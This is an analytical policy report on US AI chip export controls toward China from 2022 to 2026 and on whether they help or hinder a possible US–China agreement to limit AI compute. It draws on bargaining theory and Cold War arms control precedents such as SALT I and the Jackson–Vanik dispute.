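# US Chip Export Controls and the Prospects for a US–China Agreement to Limit AI Compute

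## The chip controls and what a US–China limit on AI compute would be

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Under these controls, companies need a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. The Chinese government calls the controls containment. Over the same period, researchers in both countries have discussed whether the two governments might one day agree to limit the computing power used for AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. Observers disagree about whether the chip controls have made one unachievable, made one more likely, or had little effect.

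### Why the controls fall on computing power

Developers build AI models from algorithms, data and compute, which is the processing power that trains and runs the models. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can't recall an algorithm once someone has published it, and anyone who holds a dataset can copy it at almost no cost and send it over a network. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that have to be shipped across borders and housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so officials can count them and sometimes stop shipments.

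The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 think-tank analysis, three US firms (Nvidia, Google and Amazon) accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. That figure seems to count chips by designer rather than operator, since Nvidia sells most of the chips it designs, so some of the capacity is probably in Chinese data centres. The United States, Europe and Japan add 89% of the value in the market for chipmaking tools. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines for the most advanced step, printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and each machine costs over $100 million.

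Chip controls and a limit on AI compute matter mainly because compute affects how good a model is. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he had argued in 2020 that Washington should focus on computing power instead of data. His reason was the scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them.

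The unit for that computation is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it, and there are two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model, with a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. If 25,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of that peak, they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly the same total.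 An inspector who knew the hardware and the dates could therefore estimate what size of model was within reach without seeing the model.

A US rule of November 2026 already sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

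### What a licence requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods with technical thresholds for each. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China must apply to the Bureau, and officials judge the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default, which amounts to a ban, according to Morgan Lewis' law firm alert *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale against stated conditions. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls by changing either the thresholds or how officials treat applications.

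The requirement also applies outside the United States. All high-end chips have some connection to the United States through the software, designs or tools used to make them, and the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* describes how the 2022 rule uses that connection to cover chips that foreign manufacturers make.

The executive branch can grant an export licence without a vote in Congress, which makes chips easy to offer in a bargain. It also makes the offer easy to withdraw, so a Chinese negotiator would presumably value it less. The executive branch may not keep this flexibility. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills that the American Action Forum reviews, would write limits on high-end chip exports into statute. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated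 Press that some senators want Congress to review individual licences.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools bound for China.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), added a second threshold to catch chips that makers had redesigned to slip under the first, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they take delivery.
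- January 2025: In the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up licensing for most of the world and added a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
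- April to August 2025: The same administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to fit the earlier thresholds, and then allowed them again.
- December 2025 to January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put case-by-case review into force on 15 January.
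- November 2026: A new rule required licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

US chip controls have generally tightened since 2022, though Morrison Foerster concede that this has happened "in fits and starts". Even when the US loosens the rules, chips may not reach Chinese data centres. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

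### What US officials have said the controls are for

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in advanced logic and memory chips it "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands.

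The Bureau of Industry and Security gave narrower grounds in its formal announcement in 2022, citing weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, faster military planning, and human rights abuses. A year later it repeated those grounds and specified more, including electronic warfare, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance.

Some of the people who designed the controls had a motive that the 2022 announcement did not mention. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide progress in AI. They justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Buchanan maintained that this justification was entirely true and held whether or not very powerful AI ever arrived.

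Sullivan was more direct about the purpose of the controls after leaving office. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said the original aim was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against the United States. Large language models then changed his view of which chips should be restricted. He said he did not want to keep ordinary Chinese people from the benefits of AI, such as automated doctors. He argued that the controls affect civilian buyers too because Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military and nobody could enforce a line between civilian and military use.

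Under President Trump, the US lead in AI remained the main theme, but officials gave more weight to sales. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security spoke of maintaining "global AI dominance". When it made H200 sales to China possible, it quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, as saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November 2026, the Bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits.

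None of these statements gives preventing AI accidents or a loss of human control over AI as a purpose of the controls. The diffusion rule comes closest. In its background section, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help people without training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These are real safety concerns, but they are about misuse by other people. The rule responded by controlling who abroad may have the chips and models, and it did not ask any US developer to train a smaller model. The Biden administration did open a dialogue with China on AI risk, but Sullivan presents it as something to pursue alongside competition, not as something the chip controls were meant to bring about.

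The purpose Washington chooses for the controls affects what agreement it could later sign. If the concern is military use, an agreement might in principle address it, provided that inspectors could tell a military data centre from a civilian one, which Sullivan thinks nobody can do. If the aim is a lead "as large as possible", no particular lead is enough, and any cap that let China catch up would defeat that aim.

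### Three kinds of bargain

People who talk about a US–China deal on compute often have different deals in mind, and the chip controls hinder some of these much more than others. All of them need some verification, which is a way for each country to check that the other is complying.

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the total AI computing power that a country or company may hold or use. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to run no more than the equivalent of 20 million H100s. If that number were above what China has and below what the United States has, American companies would have to switch chips off while Chinese companies could keep adding them. A proportional cap, such as two to one in favor of the United States, would avoid this, but Beijing would have to formally accept second place. Both governments would have to declare what they own and agree on how to count a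 chip in Malaysia that a company in Shenzhen rents by the hour. The export controls also complicate a cap. An allowance is of little use to a country that cannot buy the chips to fill it, so China would have good reason to ask for access to chips as part of the agreement.

A training-run limit would cap the computation used to train any one model. Governments have used similar thresholds at home. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Biden executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶. A bilateral version might forbid either side to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about eleven times the run in the example above. It would restrict US companies first, because they are currently closest to the limit. China would give up less now but more later, since it would lose the chance to overtake the US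 through scale alone. Both countries would have to let someone see what their largest chip clusters are doing, which is more intrusive than counting chips, but Washington could sign such a limit and keep every export control in place. The limit's technical weakness is that it would not cover the computation a model performs while answering. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that developers were shifting effort from initial training to this kind of computation.

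The least demanding agreement would require only transparency and set no limit on compute. Each government might give 30 days' notice before any run above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory, and list every AI data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts. American companies would have to reveal plans and sites that they hide from competitors and from Chinese intelligence. Disclosure would be more awkward for China, because it obtained some of its chips in breach of the US rules. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei used a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until 2024, and other Chinese firms have smuggled chips on a large scale. An honest declaration would show US enforcement officers where to look, so the controls discourage China from disclosing fully even under an agreement that sets no limit.

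### Rival claims about the controls and a bargain

The foreclosure claim is that the chip controls make a later US–China agreement on compute impossible or much less likely. One argument for it is that a government that believes the United States is trying to hold it down will see a proposed cap as more of the same. Another is that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, the United States has less to offer. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a version of this worry when he interviewed Sullivan, comparing the controls to the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan granted that Beijing complains of containment and suppression, but said he had seen no sign that it felt driven to war. He also pointed out that people who call the controls a provocation tend to call them useless too, which is hard to reconcile.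 This is a fair reply to the Japan analogy but a weaker one to the foreclosure claim, since a government could refuse an agreement without going to war.

The leverage claim holds that the controls make an agreement more likely because they give China a reason to want one. Chinese developers do want the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money, as quoted in AI Frontiers. In an ambitious version of the claim, which Labenz attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, democracies would use the controls to keep their lead and later offer China a share in the benefits if it gave up competing with them. Labenz takes this to imply regime change. Sullivan rejected regime change as a goal, and he is sceptical of grand bargains generally because he regards competition as a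 "chronic condition" of the relationship. Supporters of the leverage claim also need to show that China's government would accept inspectors in order to get chips, which does not follow from Chinese companies wanting them.

The controls may also make little difference, perhaps because they are too weak. AI Frontiers found in mid-2025 that they had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. The US commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported about 1 million reduced-power Nvidia chips the year before. Yet US and Chinese models performed similarly on standard tests, and press reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting idle. A year later, the American Action Forum expected the controls to slow China but not stop it. Or the controls may be effective but not affect diplomacy, because Taiwan, military rivalry or commercial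 ambition would keep the two governments from agreeing anyway. That is roughly what one would expect if competition is as chronic as Sullivan thinks.

The foreclosure claim is more plausible if Chinese officials refuse or break off talks on AI and cite the chip controls as the reason, and more plausible still if they stay away after Washington has loosened the controls. China turning down US chips that it could have would also support this claim, because it would mean that the chips had lost their value as an offer. A trade in which China accepted a limit or an inspection in return for chips, or at least a serious proposal for one, would support the leverage claim. If that claim is right, Chinese interest in limits should also rise when chips are scarce and fade as domestic production grows. If the evidence fits neither claim, and talks start and stall for reasons unrelated to semiconductors,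 the controls are probably a side issue.

Beijing's complaints about the controls are little evidence of whether it still wants an agreement, because a government would denounce them whether it had given up on a deal or hoped to bargain them away. The claims could also both be true, since the same rule could make China more eager for a deal and less willing to believe in it.

A cleaner comparison, between years with powerful AI but no controls and years with both, isn't possible because the first rule came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. The nearest substitute is the period since April 2025, when the US government tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again within about a year and a half. This makes it possible to check roughly whether China's conduct in AI talks changed with the supply of chips, although tariffs, rare earths and presidential summits may also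 have affected its conduct during that period.

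## What bargaining theory predicts

Bargaining theory offers a way to check the logic of the foreclosure and leverage claims before examining how the two governments have behaved. The usual starting point is the political scientist James Fearon's model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because both sides lose lives and resources in a war, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon wanted to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

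### Why some deal should beat a race

In Fearon's simplest example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose side A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes to gamble, both prefer a deal to fighting whenever

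p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, whatever the value of p. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but both sides prefer some deal to fighting, however lopsided the contest is.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) applies the same reasoning to arms races. Two rivals could agree to the balance of power they would reach by arming, and save the money they would have spent on weapons. An AI race has a similar structure. As an illustration with invented numbers, let 100 points stand for all the military, economic and political advantage that the United States and China could get from advanced AI. Suppose an unrestrained race would on average give the United States 60 points and China 40, but each country would lose 10 points to duplicated spending, hurried safety testing and the risk of a crisis. Then suppose tighter chip controls raise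 the expected US share to 75.

| | Smaller US lead | Larger US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shares from racing (US–China) | 60–40 | 75–25 |
| Value of racing after costs (US–China) | 50–30 | 65–15 |
| US share in deals that both prefer to racing | 50 to 70 | 65 to 85 |

The controls move the range of acceptable deals 15 points in Washington's favour without changing its width. Contrary to the simplest version of the foreclosure claim, a larger US lead therefore doesn't rule out a deal, but it doesn't create one either, which is a problem for the leverage claim. The controls would widen the range only if they raised the cost of racing. If they raised China's cost from 10 points to 20, for example by forcing it to build a chip industry from scratch, China would accept any deal that left it more than 5 points, and the range would grow from 20 points to 30.

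One important difference between an AI race and an arms race is that data centres, unlike missiles, earn money. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In the example, a deal saves the two countries a total of 20 points. If the growth and medical research lost to a compute cap were worth more than that to them, no bargain would be worth signing, with or without chip controls.

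The terms on offer may also be less flexible than the model assumes. In *alesziegler's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer argues that China's leaders would accept a ceiling on AI only if it were equal for both countries, because they are determined never again to be at the mercy of a technologically superior power. If an equal ceiling means a 50–50 split, the United States would break even compared with racing under the smaller lead and lose 15 points under the larger one. So if Beijing will only sign an equal ceiling, effective controls do make agreement harder, because Washington has more to give up.

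Fearon doubts that disputes are often this rigid, since governments can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. For instance, China might offer something on trade worth more than 15 points to Washington. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over seemingly indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which the parties cannot trust each other to carry out a deal.

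### When each side expects to do well

The example so far assumes that both governments agree on how a race would go. Suppose instead that under the tighter controls Washington expects to end with 75 points, while Beijing expects to catch up through domestic chips and more efficient algorithms and end with 50. Each subtracts the 10 points it would lose by racing, so Washington will hold out for 65 and Beijing for 40. Those demands add up to 105, but there are only 100 points to share. If Washington expected 60, the demands would add up to 90 and a deal would be possible. The controls therefore reduce the chance of agreement if they make Washington more confident without making Beijing less confident.

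The two governments could in principle settle this by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that governments often don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Chinese negotiators would want Washington to believe that Chinese chips were about to catch up with Nvidia's, whether or not they were. If the claim were true, they could prove it by opening their factories and stockpiles to American experts, but that would show Washington what to target in the next round of controls. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's army was better than Russia's leaders thought, but revealing its plans to convince them would have made the war harder to win.

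### When neither side can commit

Even governments that agree about the balance of power may fail to make a deal, because no higher authority can enforce it. Suppose they agree to a 60–40 split in favor of the United States under the smaller lead, and that whichever country secretly broke the limit first would gain 15 points in the race that followed. The United States could then expect 75 points from cheating first, or 65 after costs. China could expect 55, or 45 after costs. To deter both from cheating, the deal would have to give them a total of 110 points, but there are only 100 to divide. If a head start were worth only 5 points, they would need 90, and the deal could hold. In this model, verification helps mainly by detecting cheating early, which reduces the head start.

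Repeated dealings often help with this problem, because each side can punish cheating later. Fearon notes that this doesn't work if the loser never gets another chance, and compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't rule out a shot in the back. AI would be like this if the first country to build a system that could improve itself gained a permanent lead. Fearon thinks that in ordinary military disputes, the advantage of moving first more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept than eliminates it.

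A deal can also fail because the balance of power is shifting. Take the smaller lead again, and suppose that 20 of the 100 points arrive in the next two years and 80 arrive later. If China races now, it expects 30 points after costs. Suppose it signs a training-run limit instead, while the chip controls stay in place and American data centres keep growing. By the later period, a race might give China only 15% of the remaining 80 points, which is 12 points, or 2 after costs. Washington could then reopen the deal and offer barely more than 2. Even if China had received all 20 early points, it would end up with about 22, less than the 30 it expected from racing at the start. Both countries would prefer a lasting 65–35 split to a race, but Washington can't bind itself to honour one. In Fearon's account, a declining power fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if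 it doesn't expect an attack.

This result depends on the assumption that racing early locks in today's odds. If Chinese companies are already using every chip they can get, racing harder now may gain them little. And if China is the one catching up, Washington has to worry about China reopening a deal. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes solve this problem by limiting the source of its own future strength. A compute cap would do this by stopping the build-up that worries the other side, but a training-run limit alone would not.

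### When the payment strengthens the other side

If Washington gave China chips in exchange for an agreement, the chips would change the balance of power. With the larger US lead, racing is worth 65 points to the United States. Suppose the two sides agree on 75–25, and China accepts limits on its AI programme in return for enough chips to bring the expected shares in a race back to 60–40. Once the chips have arrived, China can ask for better terms. If the two governments then split the gains from not racing evenly, the United States ends up with 60 points, less than the 65 it would have had by racing. Washington would anticipate this and refuse to send the chips.

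Fearon's example of this problem is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to press for more once he had them. He adds that the problem blocks agreement only when the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power. Chips are easier to divide than strategic islands. If Washington delivered them in ten instalments, each would shift the expected shares by 1.5 points, and the US could stop after the first violation.

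Renting out computing power would be safer still. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, said in the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that if Chinese developers trained their models on American cloud services, the US could in theory cut them off at any time. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, speaking with him, doubted that the US could do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese, and McGuire conceded that it would be complicated. An agreement could require Chinese customers to identify themselves. But the rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of rental, although licences remain possible.

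Even help with safety might strengthen a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warned that more reliable and controllable AI would be more useful for strategically important tasks. US officials similarly once withheld from Pakistan a technology for locking nuclear weapons because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

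### Why adversaries concede less under sanctions

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that a country concedes less to economic pressure when it expects many future conflicts with the country applying it, because conceding would weaken its position and reputation in those conflicts. Allies worry less about this, so pressure works better on them. After 1990, UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, and it still gave up no Kuwaiti territory. Israel, by contrast, agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in US loan guarantees, but only after an election replaced the government that had refused. Statistical tests in Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) strongly supported this pattern.

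Drezner expects even adversaries to make moderate concessions when cutting off trade hurts the target much more than the country that imposes the cutoff, and minor ones when the difference is small. In the example with the larger US lead, China would take any deal that left it more than 15 points. If signing under pressure also made it lose 8 points in later disputes, it would need more than 23, and the range of deals both sides would accept would shrink from 20 points to 12. Beijing would presumably lose less by signing an agreement that it could present as mutual restraint.

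The chip controls may not count as coercion. Drezner's definition requires "an articulated political demand" that the target can meet to end the pressure. US officials have given several reasons for the controls, but none includes such a demand. China's failure to offer concessions so far is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the controls give the US leverage.

### Inspections that reveal too much

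Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their government in a conflict. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to detect cheating without giving the inspecting side too much of an advantage. If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by making monitoring strict enough.

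The two conditions conflict more when weapons are small or look like civilian goods, and when they are kept near other secrets. Large AI data centres are fairly easy to find, but their chips can serve civilian or military purposes, and the buildings also hold valuable models and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect more difficulty in states that conceal much of their economic and military affairs, which is another obstacle in China's case.

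Inspections could also expose the chips that China obtained in breach of US rules. Suppose that, under the larger lead, inspections let the US cut off the supply and raise its expected share in a race from 75 points to 90. Racing would then be worth 80 points to the US, so it would accept no less from a deal. China still wouldn't accept less than 15, so the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 20 points to 5. An amnesty for chips that China declares could restore some of that range, if Beijing believed that Washington would honour it. Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq and on the arms races of the interwar period and the Cold War. Earlier arms control between rivals that denied each other technology offers a closer comparison.

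### The leverage argument

Supporters of the leverage claim argue that a country disarms as part of a treaty, not before it. In their view, China will agree to a mutual pause only if it would otherwise lose the AI race, so equal access to chips would remove its reason to sign. They add that China has already taken the controls into account. The controls have already damaged relations, they argue, and lifting them now would give up the US advantage without repairing relations.

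McGuire makes this case in the most detail. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, he put the US lead at about eight months and argued that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He expects China to refuse any meaningful limit as long as it thinks it can catch up. If China saw a wide and growing gap, he argues, it might welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its superior AI to detect and punish violations. McGuire thinks this approach is better than the two alternatives he sees, which are to let China catch up and hope for good faith, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

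The advice not to give up the controls before a treaty is sound in the model. Lifting them first would move the range from 65–85 to 50–70, and the United States would get nothing in return. Keeping them gets the United States better terms, but that doesn't show that a larger lead makes a deal more likely. McGuire argues that the lead would solve the commitment problem on China's side because China would be afraid to cheat. But it would also worsen the problem on the American side, because the United States would have less to fear from breaking its own promises if it were two years ahead.

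It is also unclear why Washington would accept limits once it was that far ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the company also thinks that a close race would push developers in both countries to release products with less testing. If so, a long lead makes racing less dangerous for the United States and weakens the case for signing an agreement. China's record on nuclear weapons is not encouraging either, since it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

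The claim that China has already adjusted to the controls is only partly convincing. Washington can't undo past damage, but it keeps tightening the rules, and the "maximum pressure" McGuire recommends would be new. Lifting some controls would be useful if it left Beijing more trusting than keeping them would, even if it didn't restore the trust of 2021. And if China has adjusted by building its own chips, it will concede less to get American ones. The leverage argument works best if Beijing has grown used to the controls politically but still badly needs the hardware.

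Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the hardware will remain so important. Smugglers get around the controls, developers such as DeepSeek have built strong models with less computing power, and countries benefit from using AI as well as from having the best model. Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask powerful models to do, and identity checks for cloud customers. The paper mostly discusses whether controls slow China down and says little about negotiation. If the controls are losing their effect, that could equally be a reason for Washington to trade them soon, while they still have value.

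McGuire thinks the controls are becoming more effective, because the best models need more computing power every year. He told Mallaby that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years. That would favour waiting. But a gap in chips doesn't translate directly into a gap in models, and McGuire acknowledged that Chinese companies can narrow the gap in models by training on the outputs of American systems.

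### Should safety talks involve the chip controls?

Mallaby is the most willing to trade, and would consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. He told The Wire China, as quoted by Domino Theory, that the controls were "an act of aggression" and that the US could compromise on them. In the podcast, he suggested that the Biden administration had faced a choice in 2022 between treating China as the main danger and recruiting it to help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint management and rejected it. They thought it much riskier than a large American lead, and they didn't believe that China would cooperate in good faith, because it regards arms control as something Washington used to weaken the Soviet Union. Chinese experts' own accounts of this are more varied.

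McGuire would continue safety talks while tightening the controls, but he would refuse to discuss the controls in those talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep the two subjects apart, but they only want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without any bargaining. They reject offering China better chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models. They criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, which is a little unfair because he writes that Trump should not seek an agreement yet, only create the conditions for one.

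MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. As they describe it, each government would take safety measures because it thought them worthwhile, whatever the other did. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway.

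Parallel action avoids the commitment problem because neither side has a reason to cheat. It could work for testing models or securing them against theft. It is much less suited to a compute cap, which a government would normally accept only if its rival accepted one too. MacCarthy and Schonander don't claim that it suits a cap. They would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust, and would handle any talks on export controls separately.

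Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, is more ambitious about the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks they could produce a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. This would still not limit compute. In a Substack post quoted by Domino Theory, Triolo objected to how Anthropic had argued for tighter controls. He thought that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical safety talks "harder, not easier".

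The United States can keep chips off its own agenda, but it can't stop China from raising them, as McGuire says Chinese diplomats did at the 2024 talks. A narrow exchange about testing might continue even if China raised chips. A negotiation over compute probably couldn't leave them out, because China would be agreeing to limit its compute while the United States was already restricting it.

### What the model leaves open

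The model's implications depend on which country is gaining, which experts dispute, and on how decisive an early lead would be. The head of a major AI lab told Mallaby a few years ago that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because self-improving AI would then settle the race. Mallaby now thinks that putting AI to use in businesses will take much longer. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly questions Anthropic's short window for deciding the competition, noting that the company's forecast for transformative AI has slipped from 2026–2027 to 2028. If the window is short, there may be no time to deliver chips in instalments or build trust.

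Fearon also treats each country as a single actor, but neither is one. Congress might block a deal a president wanted, and Nvidia and Huawei have different interests in whether American chips return to China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the number of agencies involved may constrain AI talks more immediately than strategic mistrust does.

Even with good estimates of all this, the theory would not predict a particular outcome. Fearon accepts that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one negotiation fails and another succeeds. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a single case is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Beijing might turn down a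 compute cap because it expected to win the race, distrusted Washington's promises or feared the inspectors. Telling these reasons apart would require knowing which terms it had asked for and which it had refused.

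## Earlier arms control between rivals that denied each other technology

The United States reached arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1987 while denying it advanced technology. These agreements disprove the strictest version of the foreclosure claim, that a country can't reach an arms agreement with a rival while denying it technology. A weaker version, that denial makes agreement less likely, is harder to test because we can't know what would have happened in the Cold War without the embargo. But records of the negotiations give some idea of whether the negotiators treated the embargo as an obstacle.

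### SALT I under the Western embargo

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, describes it as the main Western export control organisation until 1990. It was an informal body with a shared embargo list, and its members could approve exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study for the US Congress, lists computers among the approved exceptions. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in the controls during the 1960s changed Soviet technology policy.

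The embargo was still in force in May 1972, when President Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, as Stackhouse (2013) recounts in *Détente or Razryadka?* The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. The other agreement, SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers to the United States' 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and had begun to put several warheads on each missile.

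A shortage of technology may even have made Moscow keener to negotiate. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, the Soviet economy was struggling in late 1970, partly because of the cost of catching up with the US arsenal. Moscow then became more interested in both an arms agreement and technology from the West and Japan. This partly fits the leverage claim, although the pressure came from the cost of the arms race as well as the embargo.

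Washington was also relaxing the embargo at the time. Nixon's pursuit of détente moved policy away from an almost total ban on trade, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. SALT I is therefore a precedent for reaching an agreement while an embargo is being loosened, whereas the chip controls have generally tightened.

### Moscow rejects a trade deal and keeps negotiating on arms

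In 1972 the two governments also agreed to give Soviet goods normal US tariffs, which Congress had to approve. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment that made normal tariffs conditional on letting more Soviet Jews emigrate. According to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders first tried to derail the amendment, then offered exemptions from a tax on emigrants and later set the tax aside. In October 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reached an informal agreement with Jackson based on these concessions.

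Senator Adlai Stevenson III, angry about Soviet conduct during the 1973 Middle East war, then added a limit on US government credits. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained about it to Kissinger on 18 December. According to his *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1975), Dobrynin called the limit of $300 million over four years "next to nothing" for two such large countries and objected that Congress was interfering in Soviet internal affairs. In January 1975 Moscow rejected the whole arrangement.

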